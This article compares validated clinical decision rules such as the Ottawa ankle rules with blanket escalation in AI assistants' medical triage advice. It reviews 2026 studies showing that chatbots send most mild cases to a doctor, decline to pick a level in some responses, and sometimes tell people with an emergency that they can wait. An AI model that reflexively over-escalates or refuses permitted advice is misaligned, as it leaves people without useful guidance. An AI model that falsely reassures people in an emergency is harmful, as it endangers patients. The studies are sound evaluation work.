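# Clinical decision rules versus blanket escalation in medical advice from AI assistants

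## What decision rules and blanket escalation are

People describe symptoms and injuries to AI assistants and ask whether they need medical care. Escalation is advice to seek professional care, or to seek it sooner or at a higher level. Suppose someone writes, "I twisted my ankle, should I get it X-rayed?" The assistant might answer that ankles are hard to judge from a distance and that the person should go to a doctor or an emergency department. Giving that answer to everyone who reports a twisted ankle, whatever their findings, is blanket escalation. Alternatively, the assistant could ask a few questions (where it hurts, whether pressing on certain bones hurts, whether the person can walk) and apply a decision rule to the answers. A decision rule is a short set of findings used to decide who needs a test or care. Researchers derive it from patient data and then test it on other patients.

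Advice written for the public is often close to blanket escalation. In *Broken ankle*, Britain's NHS tells people with an injured ankle to contact its 111 helpline if it hurts to put weight on it, and to see a doctor if they are unsure whether it is broken. Most sprains hurt to stand on, so this advice would give few people with a twisted ankle a reason to stay at home.

Decision rules arose in response to a blanket policy that emergency departments had long before chatbots. In the year before eight Canadian hospitals adopted a rule, their doctors X-rayed 82.8% of the adults who came in with an injured ankle (Stiell, Wells and colleagues, 1995, *Multicentre trial to introduce the Ottawa ankle rules for use of radiography*). Yet fewer than 15% of patients who come to emergency departments with a sprained ankle have a fracture (Bachmann, Kolb and colleagues, 2003, *Accuracy of Ottawa ankle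 rules to exclude fractures of the ankle*). One ankle X-ray costs little, but Stiell and colleagues count it among the "little ticket" items, minor procedures so frequent that together they may cost as much as the expensive ones.

### The Ottawa ankle rules

The emergency physician Ian Stiell's group in Ottawa developed the rule those hospitals adopted. *A study to develop clinical decision rules for the use of radiography* (1992) describes how the group built it from 32 findings that doctors recorded in 750 injured adults. It is a pair of rules with the same structure, one for the ankle and one for the middle of the foot.

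A patient needs an ankle X-ray only if there is pain in the malleolar zone, the area around the bony knobs (malleoli) on either side of the ankle, together with at least one of these findings:

- bone tenderness at the tip of the outer knob (the lateral malleolus) or along the back edge of the lowest 6 cm of that bone
- bone tenderness at the tip of the inner knob (the medial malleolus) or along the back edge of the lowest 6 cm of that bone
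- inability to take four steps both immediately after the injury and at the examination

A patient needs a foot X-ray only if there is pain in the midfoot zone, together with at least one of these:

- bone tenderness at the base of the fifth metatarsal, the bump about halfway along the outer edge of the foot
- bone tenderness at the navicular, a bone on the inner side of the midfoot just in front of the ankle
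- inability to take four steps both immediately after the injury and at the examination

The rule's exact wording matters. Someone who could not stand on the football pitch but can walk four steps an hour later does not meet the walking item, because it requires failure both times. Secondary sources can get this wrong. *Diagnostic accuracy of the Ottawa ankle rule to exclude fractures* (2022), a meta-analysis, prints "or" where the original has "both", which changes the rule and would send more people for X-rays. A developer who copies the wording from a secondary source may implement a rule that nobody has validated.

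The rules specify 6 cm because some fractures of the outer bone come out at the back, 5 or 6 cm above the tip. Stiell and colleagues found that failing to feel that whole length was one of the most common mistakes doctors made with the rules.

Ebell (2004), in *Evaluating the Patient with an Ankle or Foot Injury*, describes a case that shows how the items combine. A 24-year-old man twists his ankle playing basketball. He limps to a friend's car and later walks, with difficulty, into the examination room. Limping counts as walking, so he passes the walking item. But he has pain in the ankle and the outer malleolus is tender, so he needs an X-ray. An assistant that asked only whether he could walk would have missed that need.

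Stiell's group made the rules for clinicians who have the patient in front of them and must decide whether to order an X-ray. The Ottawa Hospital Research Institute's *Ottawa Ankle Rules* page says the rules are meant to help emergency physicians decide when to use radiography. The institute's announcement of a phone app, *Does this ankle need an X-ray?*, says the app is for clinicians, not the general public. A negative result therefore means that a patient whom a clinician has already examined does not need an X-ray. Someone typing to an assistant has not been examined and is usually asking a broader triage question: whether to be seen at all, and if so, how soon and where. An assistant that turns "no X-ray needed" into "no need to see anyone" is drawing a further conclusion, and the rule's accuracy does not automatically apply to it.

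The rules also cover only fractures. A twisted ankle can come with other problems, some more urgent than a broken bone. A red flag is a finding that calls for urgent care by itself. *Foot and Ankle Injury*, a care guide for patients from Dunwoody Pediatrics, lists reasons to go to the emergency room at once, including an ankle that looks crooked, a loss of feeling in any part of the foot, and a foot that has gone pale from lack of blood. A bone sticking through the skin is a reason to call 911. An assistant has to ask about red flags before starting the four steps.

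### How to read a rule's accuracy

The table below shows four measures of how well a rule works, using 1,000 invented patients with injured ankles. Every patient gets an X-ray after the rule is applied, whatever it recommended, so that its mistakes can be counted.

| | Fracture | No fracture | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rule positive (X-ray) | 146 | 561 | 707 |
| Rule negative (no X-ray) | 4 | 289 | 293 |
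| Total | 150 | 850 | 1,000 |

Prevalence is the share of the group that has the condition, here 150 in 1,000, or 15%. Sensitivity is the share of people with the condition whom the rule flags, here 146 of 150, or 97%. Specificity is the share of people without the condition whom the rule clears, here 289 of 850, or 34%.

The negative likelihood ratio is the proportion of people with a fracture who get a negative result (4 of 150, or 2.7%) divided by the proportion of people without one who do (289 of 850, or 34%). This gives about 0.08, which is also the value that Bachmann and colleagues pooled from real ankle studies. Multiplying the odds of a fracture before the rule is used by this ratio gives the odds after a negative result. Here the odds fall from 150 to 850, or 0.176, to 0.176 × 0.08, or about 0.014, which is a probability of just under 1.4%. The table gives the same answer, since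 4 of the 293 people with a negative result have a fracture.

The same multiplication can be applied to other groups of people. If only 5% had a fracture, a negative result with the same ratio would leave a risk of about 0.4%, and if 30% did, it would leave about 3%. This matters for an assistant because people who ask about an ankle from home are probably less likely to have a fracture than people who have already gone to an emergency department. That is a guess, though, and the ratio itself may change with different patients and examiners.

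A positive result is much less informative. Of the 707 people the Ottawa rules flag for an X-ray, 146 have a fracture, or about 21%, compared with 15% before the rules were applied. Stiell's group deliberately accepted that most of these X-rays would show no fracture, and doctors seem to prefer it that way. *Clinical decision rules in primary care* (Heerink, Oudega and colleagues, 2023) observes that clinicians care more about not missing a diagnosis than about making the work-up efficient.

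Blanket escalation would flag all 1,000 people in the same table, so its sensitivity is 100% and its specificity is zero. The rule spares 293 of them an X-ray, but four of those 293 have a fracture. Whether that is a good trade depends on how bad a missed fracture is compared with an unnecessary trip, which the accuracy figures don't measure.

Triage studies call these mistakes over-triage, which is advising more urgent care than the reference judgement calls for, and under-triage, which is advising less. If the reference is the X-ray result, the table has 561 cases of over-triage and four of under-triage. The reference may instead be a clinician's opinion of what the person should have done given what they knew at the time, which changes the counts. For example, a clinician would say that someone with a very tender malleolus was right to get an X-ray even if it showed no fracture, but the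 trip would count as unnecessary if the X-ray result were the reference. Over-triage rates from two studies are therefore hard to compare without knowing which reference each study used.

### Safety-netting

Four people in the table go home with a fracture. Safety-netting protects them. It means telling people who stay at home which changes should make them seek care, and how soon. For ankle injuries, Stiell and colleagues say doctors must always tell patients to come back if, after five to seven days, the ankle hurts as much as before or they can walk on it no better.

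Sending everyone for an X-ray does not remove the need for a safety net. In the same trial, the researchers followed up 732 patients who had been sent home after an X-ray and found three with fractures that had been missed, because the doctor had misread the film or the fracture had not shown up on it.

The advice has to be specific to be useful. "See a doctor if it gets worse" doesn't cover an ankle that stays the same, but Stiell's advice does. The Dunwoody Pediatrics guide sets a shorter deadline of three days without improvement, and also lists a sudden increase in pain or swelling a few days after the injury as a reason to seek care. Neither source gives data to support its number of days. A builder has to set a deadline, and should probably have a clinician choose it.

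### Decision rules and triage protocols

Many symptom checkers and assistants that their makers call rule-based run triage protocols rather than decision rules in this sense. A triage protocol is an ordered list of expert-written questions, each tied to a level of care.

The Schmitt-Thompson protocols, which nurses use in North American call centres, are a good example. According to Schmitt-Thompson Clinical Content's *Office-Hours Telehealth Triage Protocols User's Guide 2025* (2025), the nurse first asks questions that detect life-threatening emergencies, then asks about problems that need attention within about four hours, then within a day, and so on down to mild symptoms that the caller can treat at home. The main levels of care run from calling 911 to home care, and the call ends with safety-netting, in the form of instructions on when to ring back. There are 264 such protocols for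 adults alone.

England has a larger system of the same kind, NHS Pathways. It supports over 15 million calls a year, according to the Royal College of General Practitioners' page *NHS pathways national clinical governance group*. It also drives the automated service NHS 111 Online. According to NHS Digital's *How it works*, call handlers without clinical training read out the questions on the telephone, starting with consciousness and breathing, and each answer determines the next question until the call reaches an endpoint. The endpoint specifies what sort of professional the caller needs and how soon, but it is not a diagnosis.

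Schmitt-Thompson protocols differ from decision rules in how their questions are chosen. *Methodologic Standards for the Development of Clinical Decision Rules in Emergency Medicine* (Stiell and Wells, 1999) defines a decision rule as a tool derived from original research, "as opposed to a consensus-based clinical practice guideline", that includes three or more variables. According to the Schmitt-Thompson *Frequently Asked Questions*, the protocols start from a survey of the medical literature, a panel of nurses and doctors reviews the drafts, and the protocols are revised every year using new research and feedback from call centres. This is a serious process that uses evidence where it exists, but it does not select questions by statistical analysis, and it does not by itself yield a sensitivity or a specificity, which must be measured separately.

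The term "algorithm" doesn't distinguish decision rules from the Schmitt-Thompson protocols, since the same *Frequently Asked Questions* page correctly notes that the protocols also meet the definition. A better test is whether a call centre may edit them. Between 10 and 20% of call centres modify the protocols, sometimes for good local reasons, such as a rural area having very few urgent care centres. Modifying a decision rule invalidates its accuracy figures. For example, removing the navicular from the Ottawa rules would create a new rule that needs its own study.

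Protocols cover more than decision rules because they have to deal with whatever the caller has. In TriageLogic's *Ankle Injury* (2026), a telephone protocol for adults, the nurse checks for a snap or pop at the moment of injury, which may mean a ruptured Achilles tendon, and for a wound in someone who hasn't had tetanus shots. The Ottawa rules have no item for either, since neither is a fracture.

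Protocols also borrow from decision rules. One of the opening questions in TriageLogic's *Ankle and Foot Injury* (2023) is whether the caller can walk "four steps or more", which Ebell's basketball player could do. The rule's sensitivity does not apply to this question alone, because it describes the whole set of findings, including tenderness.

The two can also disagree about the same person. Under the Ottawa rules, a 65-year-old woman with osteoporosis needs no X-ray if she limps but can take four steps and has no tenderness at any of the listed points. Under the 2026 TriageLogic protocol, pain bad enough to cause a limp is itself a warning sign in someone who is over 60 or has osteoporosis, because thin bones break more easily. The protocol's reasoning is sensible, but the Ottawa rules are the ones with measured accuracy. Researchers measured it in patients whose ankles a clinician had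 pressed. An assistant that contains both needs explicit instructions about which to follow in her case.

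## How often assistants escalate too much or too little

In tests published in 2026, AI assistants escalated most of the mild complaints for which doctors would have advised staying at home. Some of the same assistants told people with an emergency that they could wait a day or two. "Reflexive alarm" therefore fairly describes how they handle mild problems, but not how they behave overall. Both error rates depend on the model, the cases and how researchers ask for an answer.

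These tests use vignettes, which are written descriptions of a patient's problem. They usually compare the assistant's advice with clinicians' judgement of the level of care the patient needs.

### Mild complaints

The most widely reported test is of ChatGPT Health, OpenAI's health service inside ChatGPT, launched in January 2026. Ramaswamy, Tyagi and colleagues tested it within days of the launch (*ChatGPT Health performance in a structured test of triage recommendations*, 2026), when it ran on a model listed in their log as "gpt-5-mini thinking". They wrote two versions of each of 30 clinical scenarios, one with only symptoms and history and one that added objective data such as vital signs, laboratory values and examination findings.

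They put each of the resulting 60 vignettes to ChatGPT Health under 16 conditions, which gave 960 responses. The conditions varied the patient's race and gender, whether family or friends played the symptoms down, and whether the patient faced a barrier to care, such as (according to Mount Sinai's *Research Identifies Blind Spots in AI Medical Triage* (2026)) a lack of insurance or transport. Every response had to include one of four letters:

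- A: monitor at home
- B: see a doctor in the next few weeks
- C: see a doctor within 24 to 48 hours
- D: go to the emergency department now

Half the vignettes had one correct letter. The other half, the edge cases, accepted either of two neighbouring letters.

When the correct advice was to stay at home, ChatGPT Health over-triaged 64.8% of the time. The rate was 95.3% when it had only symptoms and history, and 34.4% when it also had objective data. This came close to blanket escalation when objective data were missing, as they usually are when someone types a question at home, but it was not strictly blanket escalation because the advice changed with the data. The study did not test whether findings people can check themselves, such as whether they can take four steps, would reduce over-triage as much as laboratory values did.

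Most of this over-triage was mild. However, ChatGPT Health over-triaged 21.9% of people who needed a doctor within 24 to 48 hours, and the only level above that one is the emergency department. Healthcare Brew (2026) reported that ChatGPT Health sent nobody without an emergency to the emergency room, and that the over-triage consisted of things like unnecessary doctor's appointments, but that can be true only of the less urgent cases.

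Kopka and Feufel (2026), in *Increasing Large Language Model Accuracy for Care-Seeking Advice*, used messages closer to what an assistant receives. They took 45 questions that people had posted on an "ask the doctor" website and corrected only the typing errors. Two physicians had agreed that 13 of the problems needed only self-care, 30 needed a doctor but not an emergency department, and two were emergencies. The researchers ran each question ten times through ten OpenAI models: the Instant and Thinking versions of GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2, three older models (GPT-4.1, its mini version and GPT-4o), and three that reason before answering (o3 and two versions of o4 mini). With a plain prompt, the models correctly classified only 13.4% of the self-care cases.

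Individual models differed widely from that average. The two o4 mini versions advised self-care in nearly half the cases that called for it, while GPT-4.1 never did. The two versions of GPT-5.2 did so once in 260 attempts, which is effectively blanket escalation.

Specialist tools can behave similarly. Jia, Omar and colleagues (2026), in *OpenEvidence errs on the safe side in a structured test*, put the same 960 prompts to OpenEvidence, a service for physicians that looks up medical literature before answering. It over-triaged 68.0% of the home-care cases. It also declined to choose a level in 65 responses, all to symptom-only prompts about home-care or routine problems. Refusing could be reasonable if the assistant then asked for the missing findings, but a person who gets only the refusal has no advice.

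Models from many more companies show the same tendency on psychiatric problems. *Single-turn emergency psychiatric triage across 15 frontier AI chatbots* (Weilnhammer, Luettgau and colleagues, 2026) tested three Claude models (Opus 4.6, Sonnet 4 and Sonnet 4.6), three GPT models (4o, 5 and 5.4), three Gemini models (2.5 Flash, 2.5 Pro and 3.1 Pro), Grok-3, Grok-4, DeepSeek-V3.2, Llama 4 Maverick, Mistral Large 2512 and Qwen3-235B. A language model wrote the 112 vignettes and a psychiatrist checked them. Of the 786 wrong answers, 763 were too urgent. The models did worst on people who needed an assessment within a week, and gave 80.4% of them more urgent advice than that. About 95% of all errors were off by only one level of urgency, so the typical mistake was to recommend an appointment some days earlier than necessary.

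Several of the study's authors work for Microsoft, which sells a competing health assistant, although the study covers none of Microsoft's own products.

Of the four tests in the table, the first two used the same prompts and the same four levels of care. The other two each defined the lowest level a little differently, so their rates aren't strictly comparable with the rest.

| Study | System | Lowest-urgency cases escalated | Emergencies under-triaged | Emergency vignettes |
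|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ramaswamy and colleagues | ChatGPT Health | 64.8% | 51.6% | 4 |
| Jia and colleagues | OpenEvidence | 68.0% | 12.5% | 4 |
| Kopka and Feufel | Ten OpenAI models, plain prompt | 86.6% | 0% | 2 |
| Weilnhammer and colleagues | 15 chatbots | 53.8% | 5.5% | 28 |

### Missed emergencies

The 51.6% in the first row, which made headlines, represents 33 misses in 64 responses to only four vignettes. These were two versions each of a worsening asthma attack and diabetic ketoacidosis, a dangerous build-up of acid in the blood of people with diabetes. Asthma accounts for 28 of the 33 misses. All 33 were answer C, which was to see a doctor within 24 to 48 hours.

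The 16 conditions do not make up for having so few scenarios. One of the journal's reviewers pointed out that the variations mostly left the advice unchanged, so the researchers had not really tested the system 960 times. In reply to an earlier question about the number of emergencies, Ramaswamy and colleagues added four textbook ones: stroke, anaphylaxis (a severe allergic reaction), bacterial meningitis and a tear in the aorta. ChatGPT Health sent all 128 of those cases to the emergency department. Across all six scenarios, it missed 33 of 192, or 17%. This shows how much the headline rate depends on which emergencies the researchers chose, but 17% isn't a better estimate of the real rate, because the mix of scenarios is arbitrary.

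In the asthma case that ChatGPT Health got wrong, the patient is 36, has wheezed for 12 hours and has used a rescue inhaler four times with only partial relief. In the fuller version, the patient can also blow out much less air than normal, and carbon dioxide is building up in the blood. ChatGPT Health noted that the attack was persisting but treated other signs as reassuring, such as "you can speak in full sentences and aren't using neck muscles". Girish Nadkarni, the study's senior author, told OPB's *ChatGPT might give you bad medical advice, studies warn* (2026) that the errors came in cases with an "element of time", where the bot misjudged how long a patient could wait.

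Weilnhammer and colleagues found something similar in the 23 of 415 trials in which chatbots under-triaged a psychiatric emergency. The responses often identified severe deterioration but gave the absence of a classic danger sign, such as an active intention to die, as the reason for a lower triage level. In both studies, the models' reassurance rested on the absence of one alarming finding, which nobody had shown to be sufficient grounds. A validated rule specifies which findings must all be absent to justify reassurance.

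A model's stated confidence does not help catch these misses, because all 23 came with a high confidence rating. In the ChatGPT Health data, confidence did not predict whether an answer was right once the researchers adjusted for vignette difficulty.

ChatGPT Health also has a separate safeguard, a banner with the number of a suicide crisis line. The researchers tested it with 14 vignettes about suicidal thoughts, and it appeared for only four. In one scenario, it appeared in all 16 responses when the message contained only symptoms, but in none when the researchers added normal laboratory results, which have no bearing on the danger of suicide. The banner should appear whenever a message describes suicidal thoughts, regardless of what else the message contains.

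### How the answer format changes the count

Unlike ordinary messages, the prompts in the ChatGPT Health test required the system to use only the information given and to choose one letter even if it would normally ask clarifying questions. An OpenAI spokesperson told Healthcare Brew that this design "does not reflect how health conversations in ChatGPT typically unfold" and was misleading about real-world performance. The company told Medical Economics that it had built ChatGPT Health for conversations in which patients answer follow-up questions, that only a limited number of users had access, and that it was still working on safety before a wider release. Pulse's *ChatGPT failed to spot over 50% of medical emergencies, study finds* also reports OpenAI's statement that it continuously updates the model.

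In *Evaluation format, not only model capability, shapes measured triage failure*, Fraile Navarro, Sheng and colleagues (2026) tested part of this objection. They ran the same 60 vignettes, without the 16 variations, through GPT-5.3 Instant, GPT-5.4, Claude Sonnet 4.6, Claude Opus 4.6, Gemini 3 Flash and Gemini 3.1 Pro. They used either the original wording or a rewrite in a patient's own words, and asked for either a letter or an ordinary answer. Two language models then assigned a letter to each ordinary answer.

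| Wording of the message | Form of the answer | Emergencies under-triaged (4 vignettes) | Correct on all 60 vignettes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | Letter | 17% | 81.8% |
| Original | Free text | 35% | 80.6% |
| Patient's own words | Letter | 21% | 84.4% |
| Patient's own words | Free text | 50% | 78.7% |

Overall accuracy barely changes across formats, but the emergency rate differs threefold between the best and worst. Every free-text answer scored as a miss recommended care at level C, and many look better when read in full. For the patient with type 1 diabetes and symptoms of ketoacidosis, the models typically advised checking glucose and ketones now, being seen the same day, and going to the emergency department if the readings were high or the patient could not take them. The scorers were told to grade the main recommendation and ignore such conditions, so they graded "be seen today"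 as C. When the same models had to answer the same message with one letter, they chose D every time.

Of all the free-text answers, 60% made escalation depend on something the person had to check or watch for, and 37% asked at least one question. This supports OpenAI's complaint that a single exchange is a poor test of a conversation. Axios' *40 million people turn to ChatGPT for health care* (2026) had already reported that GPT-5 models were more likely than earlier models to ask follow-up questions.

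The reply does not show that the models escalate enough, though. When the prompt gave only symptoms, the asthma patient got a D in only 4 of 12 responses to the original prompt and in none of the 12 free-text responses to the rewrite. Fraile Navarro and colleagues report that their own clinician did not think D was the only defensible answer for this patient, but that is one physician disagreeing with the three who set the reference answer from published guidelines. The most important case in the dispute therefore remains unsettled. Fraile Navarro and colleagues also acknowledge that their design can't fully separate a change in the models' advice from a change in how the scorers grade it, because each format produced a fresh answer.

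The effect of format also doesn't always run in one direction. In a separate experiment with another asthma case, the same team found that GPT-5.2 chose the emergency department in 4 of 25 runs when it had to answer with a letter and in all 25 when it could write freely. Gemini 3.1 Pro chose it in none of the letter runs and all 25 of the free-text runs. Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6 each got all 25 right in both formats. A builder therefore can't correct a published error rate by a fixed amount, and has to test the assistant in the format its users will see.

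A fair benchmark for these six models is also lower than 51.6%, because ChatGPT Health missed one of the four unvaried emergency vignettes. The replication tested the models directly, not the ChatGPT Health product, so it cannot show that the product was safe.

Ramaswamy and colleagues argue that their tidy vignettes make the task easier, so real users who send incomplete messages would probably get no better advice. That is plausible, but follow-up questions could fill some of the gaps in those messages. Fraile Navarro's team says the most important missing experiment would let the model ask questions and receive scripted answers.

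Conversation can also make advice worse. CBINEWS's *OpenAI推出ChatGPT健康功能，次日即被诉要求下架* (2026) describes a lawsuit by a former pastor in Florida. He alleges that GPT-4o dismissed his dizziness and swings in blood pressure, and that he put off treatment for about six weeks before nearly dying of blood clots in his lungs. OpenAI denies the claims and says that ChatGPT is no substitute for medical care. GPT-4o is among the most cautious models in these studies when responding to single messages. It caught all 28 psychiatric emergencies and advised self-care in only 2.3% of the cases where Kopka and Feufel's physicians considered self-care appropriate. If the allegation is true, that caution did not last through a long conversation.

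### When family or friends play down the symptoms

People often add what someone else thinks, such as "my husband says it's just a sprain". In the ChatGPT Health test, the odds that the recommendation changed were 11.7 times as high when family or friends made remarks that minimised the symptoms as when they didn't.

The effect is smaller than that odds ratio makes it seem. The recommendation changed in 13.3% of edge-case responses with the remark and 3.3% without it, and those percentages alone give an odds ratio of about 4.5. The published ratio is higher because the statistical model compares responses within the same vignette. That ratio also has a wide confidence interval, from 3.7 to 36.6. Just over half of the 40 changes (21) were towards less urgent care. Only three of the 480 edge-case responses fell below the lowest level the physicians considered acceptable.

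The remark had no significant effect where a vignette had one correct answer. Jia and colleagues found no significant effect in OpenEvidence at all. Claude Opus 4.6 may be more susceptible. In Fraile Navarro and colleagues' tests of the original symptom-only prompts, it recommended emergency care for only 7 of 16 versions of the asthma case and 9 of 16 versions of the diabetes case, and its answers varied most when the remark was present. GPT-5.2 recommended emergency care for all 32 versions. A builder should include such remarks in tests, but the evidence doesn't show that they reliably make assistants less likely to escalate.

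### Why models over-escalate

Risk-averse training is the most common explanation for over-escalation. Kopka and Feufel mention built-in safety measures as a possible cause. Weilnhammer and colleagues speculate that the models may have learned caution from text full of stories about people getting worse, or from companies' later safety training. Neither study compared a model before and after such training. The best indirect evidence is the change between two versions of the same product. GPT-5.1 Thinking recognised 16.9% of self-care cases with a plain prompt, and GPT-5.2 Thinking recognised 0.8%. A change by OpenAI probably caused the drop, but the study cannot identify which one.

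A bias toward the middle categories is a weaker explanation. ChatGPT Health was most accurate on the two middle levels and least accurate on home care and emergencies, which Ramaswamy and colleagues attribute to training data with too few extreme cases. A reviewer suggested this explanation, and the study did not test it. Other results count against it as a general explanation. ChatGPT Health got every textbook emergency right, and the 15 chatbots in the psychiatric study were least accurate on the middle levels and most accurate on emergencies. ChatGPT Health's low accuracy on emergencies comes mostly from a single asthma scenario.

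There is better evidence that the models can rank cases by urgency but put the cut-offs in the wrong places. The psychiatric study found that chatbots ordered the vignettes similarly even when their accuracy differed widely. The researchers then worked out a separate fixed rule for relabelling each chatbot's answers and applied these rules to answers to newly worded messages about the same vignettes. Accuracy rose and the chatbots caught just as many emergencies. This suggests that chatbots could over-triage less without missing more emergencies, although nobody has yet shown that the relabelling works on new cases. Chatbots that missed fewer emergencies than others still tended to over-triage more.

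Saying that the cut-offs are misplaced describes the error but doesn't explain how it arose. The description matters in practice because a builder can move a cut-off without retraining the model.

Missing information also contributes to over-triage. Adding objective data to the scenarios cut over-triage of home-care cases by about 61 percentage points in ChatGPT Health and by about 21 in OpenEvidence, from 78.7% to 57.8%. Both versions described the same cases, so differences between illnesses can't explain the drop. But missing information can't be the whole cause, because the chatbots also over-triaged about half of the least urgent psychiatric messages, which contained every fact needed to choose a triage level.

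Some of the chatbots' apparent error also comes from disagreement among the clinicians whose ratings served as the reference. Pairs of clinicians who rated the same psychiatric vignette agreed 63.1% of the time, and a clinician and a chatbot agreed 58.2% of the time. Clinicians agreed less often on the middle levels, where the chatbots looked worst. Even so, the chatbots did worst on the one-week level when the researchers counted only vignettes on which at least three quarters of the clinicians agreed.

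### What prompting can change

Instructions might move the cut-offs if they are partly a matter of habit. Kopka and Feufel tried two prompts based on how experienced people make decisions under uncertainty. In one, they told the model to check whether the situation matched a typical case, recall the usual decision for it, and imagine carrying it out to see whether it would work. With this prompt, the models recognised 29.8% of self-care cases, up from 13.4%. In the other, they told the model to form an interpretation and look for facts that did not fit, which raised the share to 24.6%.

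GPT-4.1 improved most with the first prompt, from zero to 43.8%. GPT-5.2 stayed near zero with every prompt. Accuracy on the cases that needed a doctor hardly changed. The models did start to miss an emergency in 1 or 2% of runs, but the set had only two emergencies, too few to measure that risk properly.

Fraile Navarro and colleagues got their highest accuracies, 90.0% for GPT-5.3 Instant and 88.3% for GPT-5.4, by instructing the models to separate how serious a condition might be from how soon the person needs to be seen. They ran this only once, so the exact gain is uncertain. The distinction is useful for ankle injuries, since a fracture is serious, but someone with a suspected fracture and no red flags may not need an ambulance. Prompting is easy and worth trying, but in Kopka and Feufel's test, most models given such prompts still escalated more than half of the people who could have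 stayed at home.

### Newer models

OpenAI has replaced the model that Ramaswamy's team tested. According to CBINEWS, the version of the health service released in July 2026 uses GPT-5.5 Instant for free users and GPT-5.6 Sol for paying users. *OpenAI Brings Improved Health Responses To Free ChatGPT* (Southern, 2026) reports OpenAI's statement that GPT-5.5 Instant performs about as well as its frontier models on its own health evaluations. A general health score does not give the rates of over-triage and under-triage, so one rate could rise and the other fall while the score improves.

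The newest general-purpose models in the tests above, including GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, were already available in March 2026, so their error rates may not apply to models from the end of that year. Newer models may not do better, however. When Weilnhammer's team compared older and newer versions within four model families, overall accuracy rose in two and fell in two, while the detection of emergencies hardly changed.

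None of the scenarios in the ChatGPT Health test is an injury, so its figures can't show what an assistant will advise about a twisted ankle. A builder could find out with a small test, by writing pairs of messages about the same ankle, one that meets the Ottawa criteria for an X-ray and one that doesn't, and counting how often the advice differs. An assistant that sends both people to a doctor every time is using blanket escalation.

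## Deciding whether to escalate everyone or apply a rule

Sending everyone with a twisted ankle to a doctor may still be the best advice an assistant can give. That depends on how likely a fracture is once the person has answered the questions, and on how much worse a missed fracture is than a wasted trip.

### The decision threshold

Pauker and Kassirer (1980), in *The threshold approach to clinical decision making*, worked out how likely a disease must be before a doctor should treat it without being certain. The same reasoning works for advice to seek care. It needs two quantities:

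- C is the harm of a needless escalation, meaning everything a person without the condition loses by going: time, money, worry and any injury from tests.
- B is the benefit of prompt care to a person who has the condition, meaning how much better off they are for going now than for staying at home, after subtracting the trouble of the visit.

If the probability that the person has the condition is p, advising them to go has an average benefit of p × B and an average harm of (1 − p) × C. The benefit exceeds the harm when p is above the decision threshold, C/(C + B). Djulbegovic, Hozo and colleagues (2018), in *The threshold model revisited*, write the threshold as 1/(1 + B/H), with H for harm in place of C, which shows that only the ratio matters. Setting the threshold therefore only requires judging how many wasted trips would be as bad as one missed fracture.

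B is easy to overstate. With good safety-netting, someone who stays at home with a fracture should be seen about a week later, so B is the harm of a week's delay, not of a fracture that is never treated.

C depends on where the assistant sends the person. It is lower for a call to a nurse than for an evening in an emergency department, so a smaller risk justifies the call. Pauker and Kassirer's model also includes a middle option. A doctor does nothing if the probability is below a "testing" threshold, treats at once if it is above a higher "test-treatment" threshold, and orders a test if it is in between. An assistant can likewise suggest a routine appointment to someone whose risk is too high for staying at home but too low for the emergency department.

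### The threshold for a twisted ankle

A negative result on the Ottawa rules has a likelihood ratio of about 0.08, so it leaves a fracture risk of roughly 1.4% if 15% of people have a fracture and about 0.4% if 5% do. The table compares those risks with three possible thresholds.

| B compared with C | Threshold | Advice at a risk of 1.4% | Advice at a risk of 0.4% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 times | 2.0% | Stay at home | Stay at home |
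| 100 times | 1.0% | Go | Stay at home |
| 300 times | 0.3% | Go | Go |

At 1.4%, the advice changes when B is about 70 times C. Among the 1,000 invented patients earlier, the rule spares 289 people a needless X-ray and misses four fractures, which gives almost the same ratio, about 72 to one.

People who test positive on the rule have a risk of about 21%, which justifies going if B is more than about four times C. The rule is therefore useful when B is between about 4 and 70 times C. If B is higher, everyone should go whatever their findings, and if it is lower, even the people the rule flags should stay at home.

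The 1.4% is uncertain. Bachmann and colleagues give a confidence interval of 0.03 to 0.18 for the likelihood ratio, which would leave a risk of between 0.5% and 3.1%. At 0.5%, a person who puts B at 100 times C should stay at home, and at 3.1%, a person who puts B at 50 times C should go.

### Who should set the threshold

Two people can agree that the risk is 1.4% and still disagree about whether to seek care, because the rule gives a probability and the threshold for acting on it is a value judgement. A retired person who lives beside a hospital loses little by having an ankle checked. Someone who would lose a day's pay may reasonably accept more risk. Djulbegovic and colleagues add a weight to the formula for how much the decision-maker minds the harms of treatment compared with those of the disease, and doubling that weight doubles the threshold.

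Institutions make this judgement too, sometimes openly. NICE's *Suspected cancer* (2015) tells English GPs which patients to refer urgently. Few recommendations in the previous version corresponded to a cancer risk below 5%. The guideline group wanted a lower threshold and settled on 3% after considering the expense and clinical downsides of referring more people. NICE used a lower threshold for children, without giving a number. By the formula, a 3% threshold means that promptly referring one person with cancer is worth about 32 needless referrals.

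Many patients would choose a lower threshold. In *Preferences for cancer investigation*, Banks, Hollinghurst and colleagues gave 3,469 people in English GP surgeries descriptions of symptoms with a stated cancer risk of 1%, 2%, 5% or 10%. In the first vignette, 88% chose to be tested, and the researchers found no strong evidence overall that a higher risk made people more likely to say yes. Agreeing to a hypothetical test takes no time or effort, so real thresholds are probably somewhat higher. Even in the vignettes, people with a shorter journey to the testing centre were more likely to accept tests for bowel or lung cancer.

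Doctors' thresholds also shift for reasons that have little to do with the next patient. Winkler, Gerlach and colleagues (2023), in *Determinants of referral for suspected coronary artery disease*, interviewed nine German GPs about patients with possible heart disease. One GP described a nurse who had asked for an orthopaedic referral for back pain, turned out to be having a heart attack, and died. The GP had made no error, but now sends patients to hospital on the slightest suspicion. Another had seen an 82-year-old woman die six months after heart surgery that followed a referral, and now prefers to wait and see. An assistant can avoid this drift by applying the same threshold to everyone, but a badly chosen threshold will then be wrong for every user.

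Researchers disagree about who should choose. Djulbegovic and colleagues want the threshold to reflect the values of the person deciding. Bachmann and ter Riet (2004), writing about the Ottawa rules, argue that society at large should decide how much testing to offer, rather than doctors or patients. A builder could do some of both by having clinicians set a default and telling the person the risk in plain terms, such as "about 1 in 70 people with your answers has a fracture". Anyone who still wants an X-ray could then get one.

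### The case for escalating everyone

Four arguments favour blanket escalation: missing a serious illness is worse than causing a needless visit, nobody has examined the person, people's reports of their symptoms are unreliable, and missed illnesses draw more blame than needless visits.

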